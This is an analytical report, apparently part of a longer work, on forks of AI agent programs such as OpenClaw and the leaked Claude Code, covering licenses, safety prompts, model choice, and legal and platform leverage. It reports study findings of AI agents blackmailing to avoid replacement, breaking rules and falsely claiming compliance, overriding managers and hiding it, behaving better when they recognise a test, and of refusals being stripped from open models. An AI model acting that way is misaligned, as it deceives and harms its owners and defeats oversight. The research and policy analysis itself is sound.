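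Moonshot at first raised concerns that Cursor had violated its license, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*. Cursor's reported revenue was above the license's revenue threshold, and its interface didn't mention Kimi. A Cursor executive then confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, and one of the founders said it had been a mistake not to mention this. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing possible base models on coding knowledge and other measures, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

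Moonshot ended the dispute with a statement saying that Cursor used the model under an authorized commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a hosting company. It also congratulated Cursor on the launch, and nobody sued. The terms of the partnership don't seem to be public, so it is unclear whether they released Cursor from the duty to display the name or whether Moonshot chose not to enforce it.

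Moonshot set stricter terms for its next model than before. Willison reports that the license for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, requires large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. This requirement protects Moonshot's income, so the company has a reason to enforce it that it wouldn't have for a ban on harassment.

The license audits could easily miss such a dispute. ScanCode LicenseDB, the license database for the tool used in both Jewitt audits, classifies Moonshot's modified MIT license as permissive. An audit that adopted this classification would record no drift if someone released a derivative of a Kimi model under the plain MIT license, even though the derivative's stated license would no longer include the duty to display the name.

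### How far the findings apply to agent code

The audits provide no direct evidence about whether agents behave worse after a fork. A license label is a claim about people's obligations, so changing it from OpenRAIL to MIT doesn't affect the text a model produces. The change may not even alter those obligations, because an uploader can't waive terms that belong to someone else. A safety prompt does affect the model's output, so deleting it can immediately change what an agent does.

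A retrained model usually gets a new page on Hugging Face, where the license is lost if the uploader forgets to enter it again. A fork of an agent program, by contrast, keeps the safety prompt and the license until somebody deletes them. Forks should therefore lose safety rules less often than retrained models lose license terms, at least where the forker has no opinion about the rules.

Rewrites such as ZeroClaw are closer to the retrained models, because their developers also have to add the old terms or rules again. Calling a model by name is a different case, because the programs in these audits don't copy the model. Wang and colleagues removed forked repositories from their data, so their 52 percent figure doesn't cover forks.

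About three-quarters of the programs on GitHub had a complete license and copyright notice in their files, compared with about 3 percent of the models on Hugging Face. These were mostly the programs' own licenses, so the figures don't measure whether inherited licenses survive. But they suggest that people maintain a document more reliably when it has a customary place among the files. An agent developer who wants forkers to notice a safety rule would do better to put it in a clearly named file in the repository than to mention it on the project's website.

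People also have different reasons for dropping a restrictive license and dropping a Safety section. A restrictive license can put off even customers who have no intention of breaking it, because their lawyers must read it first, so an uploader benefits from replacing it with MIT. OpenClaw's Safety section has no comparable drawback for most users, so an approval step may be the closer counterpart of a restrictive license.

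## What experiments show about safety prompts and safety training

Finding out what an agent loses when a fork drops its safety prompt requires running the agent on the same tasks with and without the rules. Researchers have done this several times since 2025, mostly by adding rules to a prompt and measuring how much misconduct remains. They did not delete OpenClaw's own Safety section in any of the experiments described here.

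### The same agent with and without rules

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested OpenClaw under conditions close to ordinary use, running it on a Mac Mini with live connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe (in test mode) and the computer's files. In each of 12 scenarios, a request could lead to serious harm, such as refunding every recent charge, permanently deleting recent email or sending out the owner's passport scan. A run counted as harmful if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. Most of the study concerns attacks on the agent's memory, but for each setup it also includes 60 runs without any attack, five per scenario.

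With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, the agent did harm in 16 of the 60 runs without an attack (26.7 percent). After the researchers added safety principles to AGENTS.md, such as confirming before acting on outside systems, it did harm in eight of 60 (13.3 percent). With so few runs, some of that drop could be luck. The standard prompt presumably already contained the three-line Safety section, so the experiment measures the effect of adding more rules, and the section's own effect might be larger or smaller.

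Two other additions did better. Adding facts to the agent's memory file, such as the fact that refunds are irreversible, cut the rate to 8.3 percent. A skill with a checklist to go through before each action left one harmful run in 60 when the agent loaded it at the start of the session, but had little effect when it was only present in the workspace. A fork could therefore keep the skill file but lose most of its benefit by no longer loading it.

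In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on imitation versions of Slack, Gmail and three other Google services. Their prompt had five safety rules, such as checking before destructive actions, and five rules about doing the job properly, such as processing every item. The table covers the 24 tasks that tested safety, with five runs of each. In every row the agent also had instruction files for the services, because without any help it could do almost nothing, safe or unsafe.

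| Program and model | Unsafe actions, without and with the rules | Tasks completed safely, without and with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% → 10% | 45% → 48% |
| OpenClaw, GLM-5 | 29% → 23% | 41% → 48% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% → 13% | 33% → 48% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18% → 23% | 8% → 26% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% → 13% | 34% → 50% |
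| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48% → 33% | 20% → 23% |

Unsafe actions became rarer in four rows and more common in two, but the margins of error are wide enough that the two increases may be due to chance. Safe completions rose in every row. The five rules about doing the job properly probably explain some of that rise. They may also explain why Flash-Lite did more harm on OpenClaw, since an agent that gets further into a task has more chances to do damage. These figures therefore don't isolate the effect of the safety rules.

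The first safety rule, which was to ignore instructions embedded in documents, backfired in one task. A legal review document contained a warning not to amend contracts until clients had been notified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the warning but dismissed it because of the rule, and changed all five contracts. A forker who deleted that rule might have made the agent safer on this task but more vulnerable to hostile text on others.

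### Blackmail with and without a prohibition

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports the most striking effects, but from a much more artificial test. A model manages email at a fictional company and has instructions to promote American interests. The model learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace it that afternoon with a model that has different goals. The researchers closed off the harmless ways of preventing the replacement. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs.

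They then added lines to the prompt that prohibited endangering people, using personal affairs as leverage, and disclosing confidential information to outsiders. Blackmail fell to 37 percent. In a second scenario, in which the model could leak military blueprints to a competitor, the same lines reduced leaking only from 96 to 75 percent. The prohibitions explicitly covered what the model went on to do, so vague wording can't explain the remaining misconduct.

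*From 8B to Frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the test to 22 models, again with 100 runs for each prompt. One version of the prompt adds an instruction not to jeopardize human safety.

| Model | Blackmail under the standard prompt | With the safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
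| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

Dropping the instruction from a fork would therefore make GPT-4.1 behave much worse but have no measurable effect on DeepSeek Chat, which ignored the instruction, or Claude Opus 4.7, which behaved well without it. The instruction's effect also depends on the kind of harm. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reduced blackmail only moderately but cut leaks of secrets from 54 to 12 percent.

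Forkers can also add text that encourages misconduct, as YoloClaw's maker did by rewriting SOUL.md to mean the opposite. When told in the prompt that all strategies were acceptable, DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked the secrets in every run. With the same prompt, the newest Claude and GPT models in the test still leaked them in only 0 or 1 percent of runs.

Those zeros should be read with caution, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation, the model blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was being evaluated. In *From 8B to Frontier*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test. The scenario had also been public since 2025, so good results on it are weaker evidence of how a model would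 behave in situations its developers had not seen.

The high rates don't carry over to ordinary use either. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, the only misconduct in the two scenarios was a single leak. Few people who run a fork will put their agent in a position where blackmail is the only way to succeed. The blackmail tests are useful for comparing prompts and models, but the OpenClaw tests are a better guide to what is likely to happen to a user's email.

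### The wording and position of a rule

Models seem to follow some rules much more easily than others. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compares the instructions given to a chatbot for personal reflection with what it did in a randomized trial. The chatbot responded much more to rules that anyone could check by counting, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, than to rules about its manner. Despite an instruction not to be overly agreeable, it validated what the user had said in 51.7 percent of its turns. Only one of the two versions of the prompt told it to challenge the user, and this instruction apparently made no difference.

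Much of OpenClaw's Safety section concerns general conduct that is hard to check, such as putting human oversight above finishing the task and not seeking power. If the chatbot result applies to agents, deleting those lines would change an agent's behavior less than deleting "ask before running destructive commands" from AGENTS.md. The chatbot trial is weak evidence for this, but the checklist's success in the OpenClaw tests also supports it.

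An instruction to ask when in doubt might also be more useful than it looks. In *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, on 34 cases. Most failures occurred when the request was vague or open-ended, or when someone had disguised a harmful request as a harmless one. An instruction to ask would apply to the vague requests, but ZeroClaw 0.6.9 and OpenClaw's later AGENTS.md lack one.

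The position of a rule can matter more than its wording. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models in Hermes Agent, the rival to OpenClaw, on 97 office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. In one version the user stated the rule in the request, and in another the same rule appeared in an internal document that the request pointed to. No user was available during the run, so the agent could comply only by leaving the task unfinished and reporting back.

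On average, the models broke the rule in 4.7 percent of runs when the user had stated it and in 32.2 percent when it was in the document. The models had usually seen the rule they broke. In a further set of runs that pressed the agent to finish, 98.3 percent of the violations of a rule in the document happened in runs where the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In most of the runs that a second model reviewed, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

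One task was to make a research grant payment that needed two signatures but had only one. When the two-signature rule was in the document, Gemma 4 12B stopped at first, but after two automatic reminders to keep going, it paid through a procedure meant for returned payments. When the user had stated the rule, the same model did not pay, even after six reminders.

A fork that moves a safety rule from the prompt to a handbook may therefore remove much of its effect, even if the wording stays the same. AGENTS.md falls somewhere between the prompt and a handbook. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues note in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) that the model receives this file on every turn, but not as part of the user's request. Lee and colleagues did not test rules in that position.

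A rule that a user states only in conversation can also be lost when the conversation gets too long, because many scaffolds replace the early part with a summary, which may leave the rule out. Li and colleagues cite a case in which an agent lost its safety instructions this way and bulk-deleted hundreds of emails. A fork that changes how the program summarizes conversations could make such losses more or less likely without changing any rule.

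The pressure to finish came from instructions as well as reminders. Lines in Hermes Agent's standard prompt tell the model to keep working until the task is complete. The researchers compared runs without these lines to runs with the lines, a sentence from the user, and up to six reminders. Violation rates rose from 4.7 to 8.5 percent for rules the user had stated, and from 32.2 to 43.6 percent for rules in documents. Half of the added violations occurred before any reminder arrived. A forker who adds a line about never giving up to make the agent more diligent may accidentally weaken its safety rules, and a search for deleted rules would not detect the change.

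### The same prompt with another model

Forks often change the model, as Qwen Code did, and several companies sell versions of OpenClaw with their own models. In the live OpenClaw tests, with only the model changed, the rate of harmful action was 10.0 percent with Claude Opus 4.6, 25.0 percent with GPT-5.4, 26.7 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36.7 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is twice as large as the effect of adding safety principles to AGENTS.md.

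The open models in Lee and colleagues' tests differed far more. Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0 percent of the rules in documents, and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7 percent. Even when the user had stated the rules, gpt-oss-120b broke 15.5 percent of them. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents 30 security-testing tasks with a limit on what they were allowed to touch. Depending on the model, agents overstepped the limit in an estimated 13.3 to 65.6 percent of runs.

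If someone replaced GLM 5.3 with gpt-oss-120b in a fork of Hermes, a count of deleted constraints would miss the change because every rule would still be in the code. Yet the agent would break most of the rules it found in documents if following them prevented it from finishing a task. The agent might not tell the owner about these violations. In a sample of violations, gpt-oss-120b falsely reported that it had complied in seven of 20 runs, and Gemma 4 26B did so in 12 of 20.

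The experiments give a less clear answer about which models to trust. *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026) found that the leading commercial models followed unstated rules more reliably than open-weight ones. But GLM 5.3 is an open model, and in the ClawsBench tests Claude Opus 4.6, which completed the most tasks, acted unsafely in 23 percent of safety runs, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's rate was low partly because it refused harmless tasks. On a different set of OpenClaw tasks, *Safactory* (2026) found that most models' safety scores were low and close together. Models may differ more in tests where a rule directly conflicts with the goal than in everyday work.

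The program around the model matters too. Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw and its derivatives on 205 attack cases. With Kimi K2.5 as its model, OpenClaw carried out 8.33 percent of the attempts to spread from one computer to others, while KimiClaw, a derivative running the same model, carried out 66.67 percent. The cases fall into 13 categories, so each percentage comes from few attempts, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

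Li and colleagues saw a similar gap with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Without the extra rules, it acted unsafely in 48 percent of runs on Gemini CLI and 18 percent on OpenClaw. They attribute the gap to the two programs' code. Gemini CLI's safety check lets an action through if the check itself fails, while the OpenClaw setup they examined allowed only six shell commands unless someone approved more. An ordinary OpenClaw installation has command approvals off by default, so it may not have this advantage.

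Rules enforced by code should depend much less on the model, and one experiment supports this. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call against formal rules, such as what must happen before a given action. Agents built on three sizes of the Qwen3 model followed the rules in 100 percent of cases, even when a user tried to make them misbehave. Without restrictions, the agents did harm in up to 22.92 percent of cases. This only works for rules that someone can state precisely in terms of tool calls, such as requiring approval before deleting files, and not for an instruction like not manipulating people.

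### What safety training adds

Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of test runs in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in none, without any safety instruction in the prompt. Anthropic attributes the change to better safety training. In one experiment, it trained a model on a small set of conversations in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma, and the model's misconduct in these tests fell to zero. The conversations were about users' decisions rather than the model's own, so the model seems to have learned something more general than a ban on blackmail.

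A fork that calls such a model over the internet benefits from this training however it changes the prompt, as free-code's distributor pointed out. But the training doesn't cover everything. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. In one invented scenario, managers at an AI company have overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never blackmailed anyone in the earlier test, interfered in 11 of 20 runs but told the team each time.

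Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and tuned the scenario on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures aren't a fair ranking of the models. They do show that a model with a perfect score on one test may still override the people it works for in another. OpenClaw's rule about human oversight is meant to prevent this kind of behavior, but Lynch and colleagues didn't test whether such a rule would have helped.

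### Models with the training removed

People who run an open-weight model on their own computer can remove its refusals. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports tests by Alice, an AI safety company that Orr helped found. Alice used a free tool to alter six families of open models, then sent each version 110 dangerous requests on subjects from malware to chemical weapons. The altered models complied with 96 to 100 percent of the requests. NVIDIA's Nemotron went from refusing every request to refusing none, so its strong safety training had not made it harder to alter.

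The Financial Times and Alice published further tests in May 2026. According to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report, the journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. A person with little technical knowledge can now use a ready-made tool or download a model that someone else has altered.

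The tool's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models and had downloaded them 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Alice's account mentions only "thousands" of altered models and "millions" of downloads, which is consistent with Weidmann's figures but doesn't confirm them, and he has some incentive to report large numbers.

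The 13 million downloads show that altered models are easy to get, but not how many people run agents on them. One person may download dozens of versions, automated systems may fetch the same file every time they start, and some people download a model out of curiosity or for research. But a single download can also serve thousands of people through a website, and the count leaves out models made with other tools.

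The tests also measured only answers to questions. An agent that no longer refuses to explain a chemical weapon may still ask before deleting its owner's files, because removing refusals does not necessarily remove the ability to follow instructions. It would presumably be much more willing to harass a stranger on request, so removing an agent's refusals probably reduces protection mainly for third parties.

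### Accidental loss and attempts to prevent it

Retraining can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retrained Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary collections of helpful answers, and both models then complied with more harmful requests. The researchers retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, so keeping its parameters secret did not prevent the problem.

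Both models are long out of date, and the size of the effect in 2023 is weak evidence of its size in models released in 2026. The result still matters for forks, because a developer might retrain an open model to use a particular scaffold's tools better. If the model then refuses fewer harmful requests, the developer may not notice, since the safety prompt is unchanged and the agent does its normal work as well as before. Testing the model on the same set of harmful requests before and after retraining would reveal the change.

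Researchers have also tried to make safety training harder to remove. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published a method for making a model's safeguards withstand later retraining. Other researchers soon found that fairly small changes to the retraining could defeat it. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues instead removed text about biological threats from the training data, so the model never learned the material. Their models withstood much more retraining, though they could still use dangerous information included in their input.

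OpenAI took a similar approach with its open gpt-oss models, according to The Irish Times. Kawin Ethayarajh, who studies applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that such a model may be too naive to recognize when someone is using it to cause harm.

Leaving out training data is of limited use for agents. It can keep a model from knowing how to make a weapon, but an agent needs no rare knowledge to wipe an inbox or send a thousand abusive messages. An agent that can tidy an inbox can also empty it, and developers can't remove those skills without making the agent useless. They have to rely on training the model to use its skills well, and people can undo that training.

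### Four combinations a fork can produce

Someone who forks the agent can keep or delete its safety prompt, and can run the agent on a hosted model or on an open model modified to remove its refusals.

| | Hosted model with strong safety training | Altered open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt kept | Almost no blackmail in tests, but some careless actions in everyday tasks | The model may follow the prompt, but these tests did not try it |
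| Safety prompt dropped | Still almost no blackmail, and probably more careless actions | Compliance with nearly all harmful requests |

With a good hosted model, the safety prompt mostly affects how often the model acts carelessly. Claude Opus 4.6 never blackmailed, with or without a safety instruction, but on OpenClaw it took a harmful step without asking in 10 percent of the live tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, extra rules roughly halved careless actions, so removing those rules would roughly double them. With an older or less well-trained hosted model, removing the prompt could matter far more, as it did for GPT-4.1.

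Researchers know least about forks that keep the safety prompt but use an altered model. A model that complies with almost anything might also follow the safety prompt, at least until its user asked for something the prompt forbids. It would then have two conflicting instructions and no training to favor the safer one. Researchers could measure this by repeating the live OpenClaw tests on an open model before and after altering it, with a few added requests to harm outsiders.

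If the fork uses an altered model and drops the prompt too, neither the instructions nor the model will do much to stop a harmful request. The only remaining safeguards are those the forker left in the code, such as an approval step or a sandbox. These would still work, but the user who chose the altered model usually also answers the approval requests. The controls could therefore protect the user's files from a mistake, but would do little to protect a stranger the user wanted to harm.

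## Means of pressure that a fork cannot copy

A forker gets all of an agent's code, but not the model it calls, the project's name or a place on the sites that distribute it. Whoever controls one of these can attach conditions to it that a forker can't remove by editing the code. OpenClaw's maintainers control few of them. AI companies, code hosts and phone platforms control far more, and they have mostly used that power to protect their own business.

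### Access to a hosted model

A fork that runs on a hosted model must send a request to the provider's servers at every step of the agent's loop, with a key or login that identifies an account. The provider can refuse the request, or limit or close the account, no matter how the forker has changed the code.

In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside programs that posed as Claude Code to run on a customer's flat-rate Claude subscription. The block disrupted OpenCode, a popular open-source coding agent. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* reports that Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic admitted the company's filters had also banned some accounts by mistake. According to PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non-official Claude API connections* (2026), he said Anthropic blocked the programs because they created unusual traffic and didn't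 send the usage data it relies on for debugging, rate limits and customer support.

The next month Google cut off people who had been running OpenClaw on its Gemini models through Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A Google DeepMind engineer blamed "malicious usage," but the harm he described was worse service for other customers, according to VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users*. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had joined Google's rival OpenAI a week earlier.

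In April Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscriptions cover OpenClaw and similar programs. People using these programs could still reach the same models by paying for usage, which cost some of them up to 50 times as much, according to The Next Web (2026). Boris Cherny of Anthropic said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools," as quoted in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). An agent can run all day and night, and Anthropic was short of computing capacity.

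Anthropic has since changed the restriction. In May it announced that subscribers could use outside tools again with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). In June it put that plan on hold. For now, use through third-party apps counts toward a subscription's ordinary limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*.

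Safety was not the stated reason in any of these cases. Forks of OpenClaw lost their cheap access to Claude in April whether they had kept its Safety section or deleted it, and all of them could regain access by paying. Forkers therefore gained nothing with either company by keeping a constraint.

A provider that wanted to reward forks for keeping the rules could check only some of those rules. It could look for a safety prompt in each request, but it can't see whether a fork still has the approval step, which runs on the user's machine. A forker could also send the expected text and contradict it a few lines later. Programs that had passed for Claude Code could presumably pass for a compliant fork.

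Anthropic has one rule that keeps constraints in place, and it applies to companies that preinstall Claude Code in their own products. *Legal and compliance* requires them to install and run the program exactly as published, so they can't ship free-code, the version with the safety text removed. But the same list of conditions bars them from disabling login methods or reselling Claude, so its main purpose is probably to control billing.

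### Checks on the provider's servers

A provider can also screen requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, its safeguards identified requests aimed at developing frontier language models and made the model less effective at them without telling the user. In June, after an outcry, Anthropic apologized and said it would make these safeguards visible (Willison, 2026).

This check was outside the agents' code, so forkers couldn't delete it and nobody could find it by reading that code. Anthropic had described it in the model's system card, a document about the model's testing and safeguards. Still, a user who got a poor answer had no way to tell a deliberate limit from an ordinary failure. The hidden blocklist in Tesseract caused the same problem, but db0 could fork Tesseract and remove the blocklist.

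Users can still escape a provider's rules by leaving the provider. OpenCode's developers responded to the January block by quickly releasing a version that worked with ChatGPT subscriptions. After the April change, some OpenClaw users began looking at models they could run themselves. According to Verdent, which has its own coding agent, free-code users can change providers with one setting and no new code.

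Switching an agent from Claude to another well-trained hosted model may make it only slightly less safe. Switching to an open-weight model with its refusals removed makes it much less safe, and no provider can block the switch. A provider that cut off agents for misbehaving would therefore stop people who need its particular model or won't make the effort to switch. It might also push some of the worst users toward the models with the fewest safeguards.

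### Names

An open-source license normally covers a project's code but not its name. OpenClaw was called Clawdbot until January 2026, when Anthropic wrote to Steinberger about the name's similarity to Claude. Business Today's *Why viral AI assistant Clawdbot was forced to become Moltbot* (2026) mentions an email and trademark concerns, while Drew's *Why OpenClaw FKA Clawdbot Matters* mentions legal threats. Steinberger renamed the program Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw two days later.

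Anthropic got the name change without going to court, and the program worked exactly as before. People following the project probably lost the most. Scammers immediately took over the abandoned Clawdbot accounts on X and GitHub and used them to promote fake cryptocurrency to more than 60,000 followers, according to Tenable's *Agentic AI security*.

A project that let forks use its name only if they kept its safety rules would be following Mozilla's example. In 2006 Mozilla told Debian that modified versions of its browser needed approval to use the Firefox name. Debian didn't want to ask permission for each change, so it renamed its version Iceweasel and shipped that for about ten years.

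Debian's users got a working browser with an unfamiliar name. The makers of an agent stripped of its constraints would mind a new name even less, since a name like YoloClaw is part of the appeal. A trademark rule would be more effective against a company selling a weakened agent to customers who trusted the original.

Package registries, the sites where programmers get software by name, have a similar power. In 2016 npm, the main registry for JavaScript, gave the package name "kik" to the messaging company Kik over the objections of the programmer who was using it. He withdrew all his packages in protest. One of them, left-pad, had only 11 lines of code, but so many programs depended on it that npm put it back within hours without his consent. So a registry can decide what people receive when they type a familiar name, but it can't stop a programmer from publishing the same code elsewhere.

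App stores can influence behavior more directly. Some Mastodon client developers blocked Gab in their apps because they feared breaking Apple's or Google's rules. This pressure largely doesn't apply to OpenClaw, because it runs on the owner's computer and people talk to it through chat apps they already have.

### Takedowns of the leaked Claude Code

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a website avoids liability for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes material after a proper complaint. No judge has to review the complaint first. The user can object, and the site may then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

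Since 2014, GitHub has disabled a fork only if the complaint specifically identifies it, according to GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*. But GitHub can act against a whole network of forks if the network has more than 100 repositories and the complainant alleges that all or most of the forks infringe as much as the original. It did this in March 2025, when it took down 438 repositories after a complaint from Anthropic (GitHub, 2025).

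A year later, after the source of Claude Code leaked, the same exception led to a much larger mistake. GitHub at first reported acting against an "entire network of 8.1K repositories," according to a PCMag story reposted in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. Many of these were legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public repository. Within hours Anthropic cut the request to one repository and 96 forks (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*), about 1 percent of the repositories that GitHub had disabled.

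The larger number has caused some confusion. Heise's *Claude Code Leak* counts more than 8,100 takedown requests, but that is the number of repositories. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed. That claim conflicts with the later retraction.

The takedowns did not remove the code from the internet. In April some copies had disappeared and others were still accessible, according to Verdent. GitHub can disable only what it hosts, so it cannot take down the copy of free-code on IPFS.

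A rewrite called Claw-Code was also still online at the end of April. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used OpenAI's Codex to rebuild Claude Code's core design in Python overnight, and the result collected about 100,000 stars. Jenkins suspects that it is a derivative work, which would need Anthropic's permission, but no court has considered the question. Anthropic's copyright claim is also uncertain, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90 percent of Claude Code.

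People who looked for unofficial copies of Claude Code risked installing malware. Researchers at the security company Zscaler found fake "Claude Code leak" repositories that installed password-stealing programs. An official source gives users some assurance about what they are installing, and a safety-minded project could strengthen that assurance by publishing its releases in one well-known place.

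OpenClaw's maintainers couldn't use a takedown notice against a fork that deletes their Safety section, because a notice has to allege copyright infringement and the MIT license allows the deletion.

### Android's compatibility rules

Google has kept most commercial versions of Android following its rules for well over a decade, even though it publishes the source code and phone makers may change it freely. It can do this because most customers outside China expect the Play Store, Google's closed-source app store. To include it, a manufacturer needs a license from Google, and its phones must meet Google's compatibility requirements and pass a large set of automated tests.

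Most of the requirements exist so that apps will run on every phone, but some protect users. A compatible phone has to isolate apps from one another and follow Android's permission system, in which an app must ask before it uses, say, the camera. This permission request is similar to an approval step in an agent. A phone maker can delete it from the source code but then can't sell the phone with the Play Store.

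Google's anti-fragmentation agreements went further. Manufacturers who wanted its apps had to promise not to sell *any* device with a version of Android that Google hadn't approved. A manufacturer that sold one incompatible model could lose the Play Store on its whole range. In September 2012 Acer canceled the launch of a phone with Aliyun, an operating system from the Chinese company Alibaba, after Google objected that it was an incompatible version of Android. Alibaba denied that Aliyun was a version of Android.

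The pressure doesn't work on companies that don't need Google's apps. Amazon builds its Fire tablets on a fork of Android and has its own app store. In China, where Google's services are mostly unavailable, manufacturers sell Android phones without them.

The agreements also broke EU law. In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google about €4.34 billion for abusing its dominant position through them and through other conditions on manufacturers. In 2022 the EU's General Court overturned the part of the decision about payments to manufacturers and mobile networks that installed no rival search service, and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's final appeal on July 2, 2026 (*Google Android*, 2026).

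The judges upheld the finding that the agreements could limit the market for incompatible versions of Android and so strengthen Google's position. They also upheld the rejection of Google's justifications for the agreements. In the Commission's view, all the conditions were meant to protect Google's search business and the advertising income it brings.

The Commission did not object to compatibility tests themselves. In 2018 it said Google could still have a fair and objective system to make sure that devices with its apps worked properly, as long as manufacturers remained free to sell other devices with forks. That October, Google began to let manufacturers sell both kinds of device in Europe. Most Android phones sold there still come with Google's apps, so customers' demand for the apps was probably doing more than the ban to keep manufacturers from switching to forks.

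An agent project could set up a lawful version of this system. It might test whether forks ask the user before running destructive commands, then give a badge and access to the project's collection of skills to those that pass, without punishing anyone who also maintained an unsafe fork. The competition rule that Google broke applies only to dominant companies, so it wouldn't apply to a small project.

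It is harder to find something that forkers need as much as phone makers need the Play Store. Skills are text files that anyone can copy, and ZeroClaw already reads OpenClaw's workspace files. The companies with the best models come closest to having the kind of leverage over agent programs that Google has over phone makers. But these companies also sell agents, so they could use a safety test for outside programs to handicap competitors. Users would have reason to ask who wrote the test and whether the company's own agent had to pass it.

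### European law on people who modify AI

A government can impose duties on forkers directly, without relying on a license or an app store. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems. A model becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. An agent scaffold with a model connected to it is therefore a system, and the rules for models don't cover changes to the scaffold.

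Article 2(12) of the Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency rules in Article 50. Developers of open-source models can skip some of the documentation but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They lose the documentation exemption if the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

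In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of its provider. The main test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If it does, the modifier's duties cover only the modification.

This test doesn't measure how much a change affects safety. A company could become a provider by spending an enormous sum on making a model more careful, while someone who strips a model's refusals in ten minutes does not, because that uses a tiny fraction of *C*. Deleting a safety prompt doesn't count either, because it involves no training.

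The rules for systems depend on their use. Under Article 25, someone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If a company forks OpenClaw and turns it into a tool for screening job applicants, which is a high-risk use, the company must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively, even if upstream had no such feature. The law thus requires a behavioral constraint in the fork, but this duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for uses such as hiring to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028.

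| What the forker does | Likely result under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Deletes the safety prompt or approval step from a personal assistant | No new duty |
| Removes an open model's refusals with a few minutes of computing | Doesn't become the model's provider |
| Turns the agent into a tool for screening job applicants | Duties of a high-risk provider from December 2027 |
| Supplies a fork commercially that talks to the public | Must make sure people know they are dealing with AI |

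The duty in the last row comes from Article 50 and has applied since August 2026. A business that forks an open-source agent for customer service can't use the license to justify removing the notice that the agent is a machine, unless this is already obvious. The Act is much less likely to affect a hobbyist, because it exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from a user's duties, and most of a provider's duties are written for commercial supply.

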